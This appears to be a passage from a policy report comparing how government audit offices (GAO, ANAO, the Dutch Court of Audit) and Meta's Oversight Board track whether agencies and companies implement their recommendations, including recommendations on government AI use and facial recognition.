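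GAO was open about the change and had a fair reason for it. GAO says the problems it examines have become more complex and often involve several agencies. Historically, agencies also kept implementing recommendations after the fourth year, which raised the implementation rate by an average of four percentage points in the fifth. The rate for the 2020 cohort rose by seven. GAO had been meeting agency officials to find out what was causing delays, which may have helped, but one cohort isn't enough to tell.

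Adding the average gain of four points makes the older figures roughly comparable. The cohorts of 2016 to 2019 would then have reached between 79% and 81% after five years. On this estimate, the 2020 cohort is the lowest of the five at 77%, and the apparent recovery disappears. The 2020 cohort also missed GAO's target of 80%, even with the extra year.

A five-year count includes some recommendations that a four-year count misses. For example, in September 2020 GAO advised the Federal Emergency Management Agency to explain in a grant guide how to report suspected fraud. The agency published the updated guide in January 2025, more than four years later.

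Some advice takes even longer to carry out. In May 2016 GAO recommended minimum opening hours for the call centres that serve student loan borrowers, partly because people in the Pacific time zone had trouble getting through. The Department of Education set a standard in October 2024. The recommendation was still unfinished when GAO calculated its implementation rate for fiscal 2020, and GAO never revises the rates for earlier cohorts in this annual series. When the rate is low, agencies may therefore still go on to take a good deal of the advice counted as unimplemented.

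The implementation rate also counts every recommendation equally. The paragraph in the grant guide counts as much as GAO's 2021 advice on fraud in pandemic loans to small businesses, which GAO credits with saving $16.6 billion, about a quarter of all the financial benefits it recorded in fiscal 2025.

### How much credit partial work deserves

GAO's annual rate gives no credit for partial implementation, which GAO notes makes it a conservative measure of its influence. The rate is more conservative when more recommendations are partly implemented, and the number of these varies greatly between audit offices.

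The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has published reports since 2011 on federal programmes that duplicate each other. According to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*, these reports had produced 2,148 recommendations to agencies and suggestions to Congress by March 2026. Agencies and Congress had fully addressed 1,538 and partly addressed 124. In Australia, the Queensland Audit Office examined recommendations made between 2016–17 and 2023–24. According to the Queensland Parliament, it found that 43% had been fully implemented, 52% partly implemented and 4% not implemented, while 1% no longer applied.

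| Credit for partial work | GAO's duplication reports | Queensland |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 43% |
| Half | 74% | 69% |
| Full | 77% | 95% |

The amount of credit given for partly implemented recommendations changes the rate for GAO's reports by five or six points, but it can make Queensland's record look either poor or excellent. "Partly implemented" can cover anything from a first draft of a policy to a system that needs one last test, so no fixed credit is right for every case. When half of the recommendations are partly implemented, readers learn very little from a single rate and need to see the breakdown by category.

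### When Australian auditors checked finished work

In ANAO's annual surveys, agencies report implementing over 75% of its performance audit recommendations within 24 months. This figure is self-reported and covers two years, so it is not directly comparable with GAO's 77%, which covers five. ANAO has found that about a quarter of such claims are wrong. If that rate applies here, agencies would have implemented closer to 56% of the recommendations.

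Since 2019 ANAO has also run a series of audits that examine only the implementation of earlier recommendations from its own reports and from parliamentary committees. The seventh covered Indigenous Business Australia and the National Indigenous Australians Agency. ANAO took 25 recommendations that the agencies or the government had agreed to between January 2020 and December 2022 and compared the agencies' account of each with the evidence as of August 2024.

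| Recommendations | Agency's count of those implemented | What ANAO found |
|---|---|---|
| 4 from ANAO to Indigenous Business Australia | 4 | 3 fully, 1 largely |
| 11 from ANAO to the National Indigenous Australians Agency | 11 | 4 fully, 1 largely, 6 partly |
| 10 from parliamentary committees to the National Indigenous Australians Agency | 2 | 2 fully, 1 partly, 7 still under way |

The agencies had declared all 15 audit recommendations finished. The Australian National Audit Office found that seven were fully implemented and two were largely implemented. Even if those two count as finished, one agency had closed the other six (40% of the total) too early.

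That agency was quite accurate about the parliamentary committees' ten recommendations, and ANAO agreed that the two it called done were done. The agency may have been less accurate about the auditors' recommendations because it handled them differently. It tracked them, reported on them to its audit and risk committee and wrote a closure report for each, whereas it didn't consistently monitor the parliamentary ones or formally close them. The closely tracked group had more completed work, with five of 11 recommendations at least largely done against two of ten, but it also had all of the false closures. Having to report progress on an open item every few months gives an official a reason to do the work, but also to close the item before it is finished.

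The closure reports did little to stop this. One had no supporting evidence, and the agency recorded senior officials' approval inconsistently. It didn't share ten of the 11 reports with its audit and risk committee, which still noted the closure of all 11 recommendations. An internal committee that is told only that a recommendation is closed can't catch a mistake, and readers of a system card that lists a recommendation as adopted are in much the same position.

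Other follow-up audits show how much results vary from one agency to another.

| Agencies followed up | ANAO's recommendations fully or largely implemented | Committees' recommendations fully or largely implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Selected agencies, recommendations agreed in 2016–17 | 16 of 16 | 17 of 17 |
| Department of Defence, 2021 | 11 of 14 (79%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Department of Finance | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
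| Indigenous Business Australia | 4 of 4 | none |
| National Indigenous Australians Agency | 5 of 11 (45%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

Like the others, the perfect record in the first row comes from ANAO. ANAO's first audit in the series examined four other agencies, and none could show that it had effectively implemented everything it had agreed to. The Department of Finance's record in ANAO's audit is a little awkward because Finance issues guidance to the rest of the government.

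An older audit of two departments found a similar spread. According to Singh's *Departments on track to implement audit recommendations*, the auditors judged 18 of 28 recommendations adequately implemented, seven partly and two inadequately, which leaves one unexplained. ANAO selects the agencies and recommendations for these audits, so adding up the table's rows would not give a rate for the whole Australian government. The table does show that a national average would be a poor guide to any one agency.

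The headline figures in the table also make the results look better by combining "fully" and "largely" implemented recommendations. In the Defence audit, ANAO rated 15 of the 32 recommendations (47%) as fully implemented, six as largely implemented, four as partly implemented and seven as not implemented. Combining the first two categories raises the figure to 66%.

### Whether agreement predicts action

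Agencies agreed to 152 of the 165 recommendations (92%) that the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) made in 2020–21, according to its *Implementation of Recommendations*. ANAO explains that it shows agencies its proposed recommendations before finalising a report, and the two sides work through their differences.

When agencies agree to nearly every recommendation, their agreement doesn't help much to predict which ones they will carry out. Suppose they carried out none of the 13 recommendations they had not agreed to, and failed to finish a quarter of the 152 they had agreed to. Even then, someone who looked only at refusals would miss about three-quarters of the 51 unfinished recommendations, because agencies would have agreed to 38 of them.

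The follow-up audits cover only recommendations that agencies or the government had accepted. Without rejected recommendations for comparison, they can't show how much acceptance helps, but they do show that accepted recommendations often aren't fully carried out. The National Indigenous Australians Agency had fully carried out six of the 21 it accepted. In 11 of its replies, it had also promised more than the recommendation asked, and it had completely kept three of those promises. Time explains some of the shortfall, since seven of the 21 recommendations were still under way and the newest were less than two years old.

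Paul (2026), a retired official who worked for a time in an inspector general's office, writes in *Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open* that US agencies sometimes agree to recommendations on paper while having no plan to act on them. These recommendations then stay open for years, with no objection in the official record.

In one case, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) recommended that Defence write guidance on when changes to the upkeep of its frigates should go to ministers for approval. Defence agreed "with qualification", but said that its manual already covered the subject and that any detail would fit better in other rules. Those rules belonged to a different department. ANAO concluded that Defence had in effect disagreed.

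Defence agreed without qualification to set consistent rules for putting troubled projects on a watch list. When ANAO returned, it found no clear criteria. Defence said it had met the intent of the recommendation, and that designing hard criteria for such varied projects "would be absurd". Defence may well be right, since a list of fixed triggers could miss a project that fails in an unexpected way. But that is a reason to refuse the recommendation or propose an alternative, and Defence gave it only after telling Parliament that it agreed.

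In three other cases, Defence counted the government's written reply to a parliamentary committee as implementation, although the recommendations plainly asked for more. In two more, it decided not to implement the recommendation and didn't tell the committee.

Agencies can also "note" a recommendation, which commits them to nothing and which ANAO regards as equivalent to disagreeing. The environment department noted three of six recommendations about a large grant to the Great Barrier Reef Foundation. In April 2024 the National Indigenous Australians Agency advised its minister to note 39 recommendations at once. They came from ten parliamentary reports, some dating back to 2010, that the government had not yet answered, and the proposed reply was that too much time had passed for a substantive answer.

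A plain refusal is more useful than any of these because the reviewer can respond to it. When an agency accepts only part of a recommendation, ANAO advises it to state which part it will not carry out. The health department did so in one of the follow-up audits, and OpenAI did something similar when it published its reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations on gpt-oss.

### What seems to help

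Paul lists several factors that affect whether US agencies act on recommendations. Leaders have to care about the recommendation, and work can stall when they leave. Agencies lack the resources to do everything, so they favour recommendations that fit their existing priorities. Hearings, laws and conditions on funding push them to finish, although Congress pays less attention to oversight than it used to. Some findings arrive too late to be useful.

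Paul also stresses wording, because vague recommendations and those that address several deficiencies at once are hard to close. If a recommendation asks for four changes and the agency makes three, GAO's rule counts it as not implemented. Had the auditors written four separate recommendations, the same work would have produced an implementation rate of 75%. Splitting up recommendations is good practice because it shows exactly what is missing, but it can also raise the implementation rate without any change in what agencies do.

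ANAO puts more weight on who is responsible. At Australia's regulator of pesticides and veterinary medicines, one senior official was accountable for all the audit recommendations, but it wasn't always clear who had to carry out each one. The work got done where this was clear. Clear responsibility may have helped, but simple tasks are also easier to assign to one person and might have been done anyway. Reorganisations can make responsibility less clear. When responsibility for Australia's lobbying code moved to the Attorney-General's Department, 15 months passed before the department's audit committee received a progress report on the recommendation that came with it.

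GAO tries to get agency leaders' attention by writing to them about the unimplemented recommendations that matter most, such as those that could save a lot of money. It sent 31 such letters in fiscal 2025. In April 2025 it had 13 priority recommendations for the State Department, and GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that the department had implemented six by the September 2026 update, about 17 months later. It is hard to judge whether the letters helped. GAO chooses these recommendations from the ones agencies have not yet carried out, so they may be more difficult than average, and nobody knows how many the department would have completed without a letter.

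### The temptation to write easy recommendations

An audit office can meet a target for its implementation rate either by persuading agencies to carry out more of its recommendations or by issuing easier ones. Suppose agencies carry out 90% of easy recommendations and 40% of hard ones. An office that issues 50 of each has a rate of 65%. If it issues 80 easy ones and 20 hard ones instead, its rate rises to 80%, which is GAO's target, but agencies carry out only eight hard recommendations rather than 20.

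GAO's own standards leave room for this. They call for recommendations that are specific, feasible and cost-effective, and that are addressed to someone with the authority to act. These qualities make the advice better, but they also make an agency more likely to comply. An auditor who drops a demand can therefore call the decision practical whether the demand was unrealistic or just unwelcome. In Australia, the private discussions that make open disagreement rare could likewise be removing either kind of demand.

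GAO has other targets that discourage it from protecting its implementation rate by making only trivial recommendations, or very few. It aimed for $50 billion in financial benefits in fiscal 2025 and recorded $62.7 billion, which it is unlikely to have achieved with trivial advice. It also wants at least 60% of its new products to contain recommendations.

The published figures suggest that GAO has not been making its recommendations easier. If it had, its four-year implementation rate should have risen, other things being equal, but the rate fell from 77% to 70%. GAO responded by giving agencies another year, which made the target easier to reach but left the recommendations unchanged. This evidence is weak because agencies may also have become slower or had less money, which could hide an easing of the recommendations.

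In fiscal 2026, GAO made 1,173 new recommendations, 36% fewer than the year before, from almost the same number of products. GAO may have focused on more important issues, found fewer problems, or avoided requests that it expected agencies to ignore. The five-year rate will not show the effect until fiscal 2031. A better test would be to have outside experts grade the difficulty of old and new recommendations without knowing which were which.

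Auditors can also give advice that implementation rates don't count, so an agency can ignore it without lowering its rate. In its audit of the two Indigenous affairs agencies, ANAO found that 14 of one agency's 21 recommendations were incomplete. ANAO made no new recommendations and instead listed eight "opportunities for improvement", five of them for that agency. There was a case for restraint, since the agency had just written new procedures and needed time to use them. But an opportunity for improvement doesn't come with the formal commitment to Parliament that an agreed recommendation does.

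## Audits of AI used or regulated by government agencies

The overall implementation rate for recommendations from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) is a poor guide to how agencies respond to its advice on AI. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 federal agencies about their handling of AI, and by July 2025 they had implemented four (11%). That was only 19 months, but agencies addressed seven of GAO's ten recommendations on facial recognition in about half that time. In the Netherlands, the national auditor found problems with six government algorithms in 2022, and the agencies kept using all six while they worked on the problems or disputed them.

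### GAO's 35 recommendations on federal AI rules

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined whether 23 civilian agencies were following the laws, executive orders and White House guidance on AI. One of these rules requires agencies to compile a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current or planned uses, but 15 of their inventories had gaps or errors.

The table groups the recommendations by what GAO asked for. The count of those implemented comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

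| What GAO asked for | Issued | Implemented by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct the AI inventory | 15 | 0 |
| Plan to bring each AI system into line with a 2020 executive order, or retire it | 10 | 0 |
| Review the agency's powers to regulate AI, and send the White House a plan | 4 | 1 |
| Provide guidance, staffing and coordination across government | 6 | 3 |
| **Total** | **35** | **4 (11%)** |

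Ten of the 19 agencies agreed with all of GAO's recommendations to them, and only the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) rejected one outright. For 15 of the 31 unfinished recommendations, the agencies gave GAO a target date of January 31, 2025 or earlier, though one agency allowed itself longer if its inventory was late. Six months after the last of those dates, GAO had not counted any of the 15 as implemented.

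GAO's reasons for keeping recommendations open show several kinds of partial adoption. The Departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs submitted new inventories that GAO found incomplete. The Department of Transportation followed the previous year's instructions for its inventory. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but didn't provide a copy.

OMB came closest to finishing an open recommendation. GAO had asked it for guidance with five elements, and in May 2024 listed only one as missing, a template for agencies' plans. The Office of Personnel Management had estimated how many AI staff the government employed and would need, but had not created or updated a job category for them. Counting these two efforts and the three flawed inventories as half implemented would raise the implementation rate only from 11% to 19%.

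### When a new administration replaced the rules

In January 2025 President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and in April OMB replaced two memoranda it had issued in 2024. These changes do not explain the low rate, because most of GAO's recommendations did not depend on the withdrawn rules. Agencies still have to publish an inventory every year. In July 2025 GAO still used the first Trump administration's 2020 order on trustworthy AI and its guidance on regulating AI as sources of current requirements. These requirements account for 28 of the 31 unfinished recommendations.

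GAO can also close recommendations that have become obsolete. Between August 2024 and August 2026, it closed eight of its priority recommendations to OMB as no longer valid, according to its latest letter to the office, which doesn't identify their subjects. In July 2025, GAO still described the AI recommendations as not yet implemented.

The new administration disrupted some agencies' plans for complying. The Department of Education had agreed to its recommendation only if GAO read the 2020 order together with Biden's. The State Department had planned to correct its inventory using instructions issued under Biden's order, and the Treasury had tied its plan to one of the memoranda that OMB later replaced. Waiting for final instructions was a reasonable way to avoid doing the same inventory twice, but the agencies had already had more than a year before the change of president, and the work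 was growing. At 11 agencies that GAO studied, reported AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

The change of administration also undid the basis for one of the four recommendations counted as implemented. GAO had asked OMB to publish a roadmap for its AI policy. OMB disagreed, arguing that Biden's order already listed actions and deadlines. GAO accepted this in July 2024 and closed the recommendation as implemented. Trump rescinded the order six months later, but GAO still counted the recommendation as implemented in July 2025. Without it, the rate would be 3 of 35, or 9%. The White House published a new AI action plan that July, which may serve some of the same purposes, but GAO had closed the recommendation because of Biden's order.

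GAO had asked OSTP to tell agencies which of them had to plan for regulating AI, since some might not know that the duty applied to them. OSTP had already disagreed under Biden, so its refusal did not stem from the change of president. FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI* reports that GAO made regulating AI one of its eight priorities for the office. In June 2025 GAO reassessed its priorities and removed two recommendations from that list, and none of the remaining six concerned AI. OSTP may therefore face less pressure to act, although a recommendation can stay open after losing its priority status.

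### Ten recommendations on facial recognition

GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) examined seven law enforcement agencies that used outside services to search billions of photos for a suspect's face. Six of the agencies had run about 60,000 searches before they required any training. The FBI had told its own ethics and privacy reviewers that certain staff had to be trained, but it only recommended the training. Of the 196 FBI employees who had used one service, ten had completed it.

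The agencies agreed to all ten recommendations.

| Recommendation | What the agency did | GAO's status |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE): check that users are trained | Limited accounts to trained staff, with a yearly review | Closed |
| FBI: require training, and tell internal reviewers whether it is required (2) | Issued a policy that requires training | Closed |
| Customs and Border Protection: measure use, and assess the need for training (2) | Let both services expire, told staff to stop using them and created a course | Closed |
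| Justice Department: plan when to issue a policy | Issued an interim policy | Closed |
| Homeland Security: evaluate compliance with privacy rules | Completed a review that found deficiencies | Closed |
| Homeland Security: meet outstanding privacy requirements | Reported in June 2025 that work was continuing | Open |
| Justice Department: evaluate compliance, and meet outstanding requirements (2) | Reported that it was still coordinating with its agencies, with no completion date | Open as of January 2026 |

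Customs and Border Protection stopped using the services instead of doing what GAO had asked. That left little point in measuring how often staff used them, and GAO counted both recommendations as implemented. The NTSB might have called this an acceptable alternate action. The Justice Department went further than GAO had asked, issuing an interim policy instead of a plan for one three months after the report, although Axios' *Feds need rules for using facial recognition tech* (2023) had reported that funding problems were among the reasons for its earlier delays.

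The two FBI recommendations show that an agency can fully implement advice without showing that its practice has changed. GAO asked for a training requirement, and the FBI wrote one. When GAO explained why it closed the recommendation, it cited the policy but gave no new figure for how many users had completed the training. FBI staff may well have followed the policy, but the FBI's earlier assurance to its own reviewers had been wrong, so a second count would have been useful. The recommendation to ICE was better designed to show whether practice had changed because it called for the agency to keep checking.

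The three open recommendations are harder to satisfy with a document. Homeland Security finished its review of privacy compliance by April 2024 but was still working on the requirements GAO had identified more than a year later. GAO won't close the Justice Department's recommendations until the department meets the outstanding requirements, evaluates its agencies' compliance and provides evidence. Both departments have partly adopted the recommendations by writing policies or reviewing their practices, but they have not finished the privacy work.

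GAO's register has a label for partial progress, but GAO does not always use it. GAO (2021) recommended that agencies track which outside facial recognition systems their employees used, and the register marks that recommendation "Open – Partially Addressed" for the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. It marks the AI recommendation that OMB had mostly completed only as "Open", so someone counting the labels would miss OMB's progress.

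GAO did not recommend that Homeland Security write a facial recognition policy, because the department was already preparing one. The department issued it as Directive 026-11 in September 2023. The directive barred officials from using facial recognition as the sole basis for civil enforcement, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on Face Recognition and Face Capture Technologies*. It disappeared from the department's website shortly after February 14, 2025.

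Homeland Security described removing the directive from its website as routine maintenance, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. But the department could not confirm to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, that the directive was still official policy. The board's staff recommended restoring it or issuing a similar one. Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* reports that Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that the department had rescinded the directive.

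If they are right, agents lost an important safeguard, but GAO's implementation rate did not change because GAO had never needed to recommend the policy. Losing the policy could also weaken recommendations that GAO has already closed. When GAO closed two of them, it cited a Customs and Border Protection training course that covers the department's directives on authorised use.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

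In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms against basic requirements it had developed with government organisations the year before. Three passed and six failed. The Court had looked for risky algorithms that affect many people, so these results don't show that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms are faulty.

Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full report under the Court's Dutch name, made four recommendations to ministers:

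- record agreements with outside suppliers and continually check that they are kept
- protect algorithms and their data with effective IT controls, such as limits on who has access
- check for bias during both design and use
- pay attention to algorithms when supervising public bodies that operate at arm's length from ministries

The Court had already made the first two in 2021. The state secretary for digitisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, promised to work on the shortcomings and asked technology, security and privacy officials whether their organisations could responsibly keep using the six algorithms in the meantime. The interior ministry's reply to the Court, *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022), includes the organisations' answers.

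| Organisation and use | Main problem | Written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Identity data office: checks passport photos | Could not verify the supplier's algorithm; no privacy assessment | Accepted most findings, completed the assessment and set requirements for the supplier |
| Enterprise agency: assesses claims for COVID-19 support | Weak IT controls | Had fixed the privacy problem and added measures for the other three findings |
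| Benefits office: assesses housing benefit | Weak IT controls | General controls on its computer systems already cover the algorithm |
| Police: predict where and when crime is likely | No check for bias | Rejected the Court's standard and called the risk low |
| Migration directorate: searches for existing records of foreign nationals | Weak supplier agreements and IT controls; no check for bias | Called the risks acceptable and promised to meet the government's security standard by the end of 2022 |
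| Social Insurance Bank: assesses state pension claims | Weak IT controls | Other controls cover the risk, and the algorithm is not self-learning |

Van Huffelen concluded that the organisations had the risks sufficiently under control for now, relying on the judgement of officials in the same organisations and ministries. The Court had not recommended switching the algorithms off, and an agency could keep a useful one running while checking it for bias. There was a case for keeping them running. The enterprise agency warned that switching its algorithm off could leave businesses without support during the pandemic, and the Court acknowledged that withdrawing an algorithm means more manual work and fewer warnings of misuse.

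The police objected most strongly. They argued that their system predicts crime in neighbourhoods and makes no decisions about individuals, and that the Court had applied general privacy law instead of the law on police data. The legal objection deserved an answer, but the system still needs to be checked for bias, because biased predictions can send more officers to some neighbourhoods than others, which affects the people who live there. The police also said staff always review the results, but a reviewer who sees one prediction at a time may not notice a pattern across thousands.

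Even so, after talking to the auditors, the police had begun to block certain data on arrival instead of removing it later. They complained that the Court had left this change out of its report. An implementation rate based on formal acceptance would also miss it, because the police rejected the Court's standard.

In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit called the replies from the police and the migration directorate particularly worrying because they seemed at odds with Van Huffelen's intentions. The migration directorate's reply covered IT controls and its supplier contract but did not mention bias. The directorate's algorithm searches for names by sound, so it could work less well for names from some languages.

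In a letter to parliament two years later, in September 2024, the Court rated the migration algorithm's remaining risk as "high", citing weak supplier agreements, missing bias checks and inadequate IT controls, and announced that it was auditing the algorithm again (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024). The directorate's own deadline for meeting the security standard had passed 21 months earlier. The Court had also found weak IT controls in another algorithm, used for border checks. A new ministry had taken over migration by then, but the Court did not drop its outstanding recommendations on border checks and addressed them to the new minister as well.

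The Court still examines three individual algorithms a year, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). The contents list of the Algemene Rekenkamer report shows that the Court's audit of the justice ministry for 2025 includes another police algorithm, iTrechter.

### Narrowing a rule by changing what it covers

An agency can reduce its duties without changing a rule by deciding that a system isn't AI or isn't risky. The Social Insurance Bank came close to this when it told the Court that the audit standard was aimed mainly at "self-learning algorithms and/or AI", and that its own algorithm followed simple fixed rules. It still said it was taking measures to meet the standard, but the argument would have large effects if other agencies adopted it.

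The Court had deliberately included simple algorithms because they can affect people as much as complex ones. It classified seven of the nine algorithms as technically simple and only the police's as self-learning. A standard limited to self-learning algorithms would therefore have covered only the police's, and the police rejected the standard for other reasons. Such a limit would have excluded all four algorithms that make some decisions automatically, including those for housing benefit and state pensions.

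The bank has a point that simple rules need different tests, because a program with fixed rules doesn't pick up new patterns from data and an auditor can read the rules. But the Court mainly criticized the bank for weak control over access to the system, and someone without permission can alter a simple program as well as a complex one.

Organisations can also narrow a rule by placing their AI systems in a lower risk category. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these systems, and had listed only 5% in the public register of algorithms. They placed most systems in the lowest risk category. Many probably belong there, since 167 were still experiments and others do routine office work.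 But the organisations assess the risk themselves, and the Court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, warned in the Court's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) that they have an incentive to choose a category with fewer requirements.

Reclassification can also make compliance look better than it is. Suppose an agency has checked eight of the 20 systems that need a bias check, or 40%. If it moves ten of the unchecked systems into a category that doesn't require one, its compliance rate rises to 80% without any new checks.

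American inventories depend on similar decisions about what counts as AI. Two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI, and GAO treated these as errors in the inventories. The agencies may have been right, but a shorter list can mean either better records or a narrower definition. The Small Business Administration received none of the 35 recommendations, although MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that it published no inventory for 2021 through 2024. Its first inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven uses, all in early development.

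An AI use that an agency reports can still be missing from the list the public sees. FedScoop's *Agency AI inventories not comprehensive, accurate, GAO reports* found 33 NASA uses in the government's combined inventory, while GAO had counted 375 that NASA had made public.

### What auditors can do that evaluators cannot

Government agencies, like AI companies, often find it easier to change a document than to produce new evidence. The FBI wrote its training policy within months, but two departments still had not finished their privacy work years later. Anthropic's revisions after METR's reviews followed the same pattern. Agencies and companies may also dispute the reviewer's standard, as the Dutch police did.

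When GAO doubts an agency's answer, it can use its legal right to the agency's records or leave the recommendation open until it sees proof, as it did when the Environmental Protection Agency described an updated inventory but did not send it. METR had no such power over OpenAI's unpublished danger thresholds.

This power doesn't guarantee cooperation. Officials at OMB and OSTP declined to meet GAO for its 2025 review of AI requirements, although OSTP sent written comments. OMB also gave no comments on GAO's two recommendations to it in March 2026 about privacy risks from AI. OMB has implemented 50% of the recommendations GAO made to it five years earlier, well below the government-wide rate.

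The agencies' public replies make disagreements easier to judge. Anyone can read why the Dutch police thought their system was low-risk and compare their reasons with the Court's findings, whereas OpenAI publicly explained only some of its decisions to reject recommendations on gpt-oss. The Court could also ask the responsible minister to intervene. An evaluator that disagrees with a company can publish its criticism if its contract allows, but it usually has no higher authority to appeal to.

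Agencies also can't justify a weaker safeguard by citing a competitor, which OpenAI's framework allows under certain conditions. The Dutch organisations instead cited the people who depend on their services. This is often a better reason to keep a system running, but neither is a reason not to test the system while it runs.

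## Systems that require a public answer to each recommendation

The Dutch police explained in writing why they rejected the auditors' standard, while OpenAI rejected eight recommendations on gpt-oss without giving a public reason. Some systems instead require the recipient to answer every recommendation, and someone else judges the result. Meta has such an arrangement with its Oversight Board, transport companies and agencies have one with the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and the largest online platforms in the European Union have one with their auditors.

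| | Oversight Board | NTSB | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who replies | Meta | Whoever receives the recommendation | The platform or search engine |
| Deadline | 60 days | 90 days, or 30 if urgent | One month |
| Who judges the result | A committee of Board members | The NTSB | The European Commission, with yearly audits as evidence |
| What follows a refusal | A public record of it | An "unacceptable" label | Published reasons and any alternative measures, with a possible fine if the platform is breaking the law |

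None of the reviewers in these systems can order a recipient to follow their recommendations. The systems differ more in how they treat a recipient that does something other than what the reviewer recommended.

### How the Oversight Board classifies Meta's answers

Meta created the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about what people may post on its platforms. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond publicly to the Board's broader recommendations.

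At first the Board only noted whether Meta agreed to each recommendation. *Burden of Proof*, by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, describes how the Board struggled to find out whether Meta had carried out a recommendation, or had even understood it. In July 2021 the Board set up a committee to check, and hired staff to support the committee.

The Oversight Board rates Meta's reply to a recommendation separately from Meta's later work to implement it. According to the Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*, a "comprehensive" reply addresses every part of the recommendation, gives a concrete timeline and commits to action. By December 2023, 53% of Meta's first replies had earned only the middle rating because they had no timeline. Shiffman and colleagues attribute the missing timelines to the number of teams that have to agree on a date. The Board updates its rating as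 Meta supplies more information, so Meta can still improve on a vague first reply.

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) gives the status of 315 recommendations as of August 18, 2025. The percentages are calculated from its counts.

| Status | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented, with published proof | 60 | 19% |
| Partly implemented, with published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Progress reported | 89 | 28% |
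| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Declined after a feasibility assessment | 12 | 4% |
| Declined | 34 | 11% |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% |

The last category covers recommendations that Meta failed to answer, or changed so much that its work would no longer carry out what the Board had asked. It grew from 16 to 26 in a year. In 2021, for example, the Board asked for a report on how Meta had enforced its rules in general during the COVID-19 pandemic. Meta replied that it would keep looking for ways to explain its efforts against COVID-19 misinformation, a much narrower subject.

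This may have been an honest mistake. Shiffman and colleagues blame it partly on the Board, which had made several requests at once, had not defined success and had communicated only in writing. A conversation with Meta later cleared it up. The Board now tries to ask for one change per recommendation, states how it will measure implementation and gives Meta a chance to ask for clarification.

The category combines recommendations Meta ignored with those it answered by doing different work, some of which may have been useful. Readers can't tell from the total of 26 how many were in each group.

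The Board's headline figure is that 74% of its 317 recommendations are implemented, in progress or work that Meta says it already does. (The same definition gives 77% with the numbers in the table, and the Board doesn't explain the difference.) Social Media Today cited a similar figure but reported that Meta had implemented 75% of the recommendations. Even if all of Meta's unproven reports are true, Meta has fully or partly implemented only 154 of the 315 recommendations in the table, or 49%.

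The Oversight Board had proof that Meta had fully or partly implemented 41% of the recommendations on which work had ended by December 2023, and 47% by August 2025. The share that Meta had declined, omitted or reframed hardly changed (30% and 32%). Most of the gain came from a fall in the share without proof of implementation, from 29% to 21%, so Meta may have become better at supplying proof without becoming more willing to act.

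The Board can most easily get proof of implementation when a recommendation concerns a text, because anyone can check whether Meta's public rules contain a new sentence. To confirm that Meta is enforcing a rule more accurately, the Board needs internal data that Meta may not collect or may not want to share. In December 2023, recommendations about enforcement made up 29% of those with proof of implementation but 47% of those still in progress.

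Meta also keeps its own register, and the two can differ on the same recommendation. According to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, "Implementing in Part" means the company agrees with the overall aim and will do related work. Meta marks a recommendation "Complete" when it has finished what it promised in its reply, even if that was only part of what the Board wanted. Its register for the second half of 2025 lists as complete 21 of the 89 recommendations Meta was tracking, and readers have to check the commitment beside each one to know what Meta completed.

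### What happened to the advice on manipulated media

Meta accepted the Board's advice on AI-generated content in full, but the same advice came up again two years later. It began with a video edited to make President Biden appear to touch his granddaughter inappropriately. Meta's rule on manipulated media applied only to videos made with AI that showed people saying things they had not said. This video was edited without AI and showed an action, so Meta left it up.

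On February 5, 2024, the Board agreed that the video could stay but recommended three changes to the rule. Two months later, Meta promised in *Altered Video of President Biden* to implement all three in full.

| What the Board asked for | The Board's test of success | What Meta promised |
|---|---|---|
| Cover audio, invented actions and any method of editing | The policy reflects the changes | "Made with AI" labels on video, audio and images, and a stronger label for high-risk content |
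| Define the harms to prevent, beyond misleading users | The policy reflects the change | New wording in its misinformation rules |
| Label altered media instead of removing it, on every identical copy | New labels, and a count of those applied in the first 90 days | Labels from May 2024, and no removals under the old rule from July |

Meta did make a substantial change. The Board reports that over 29 days in October 2024, users viewed more than 360 million pieces of labelled content on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. By then the label read "AI info".

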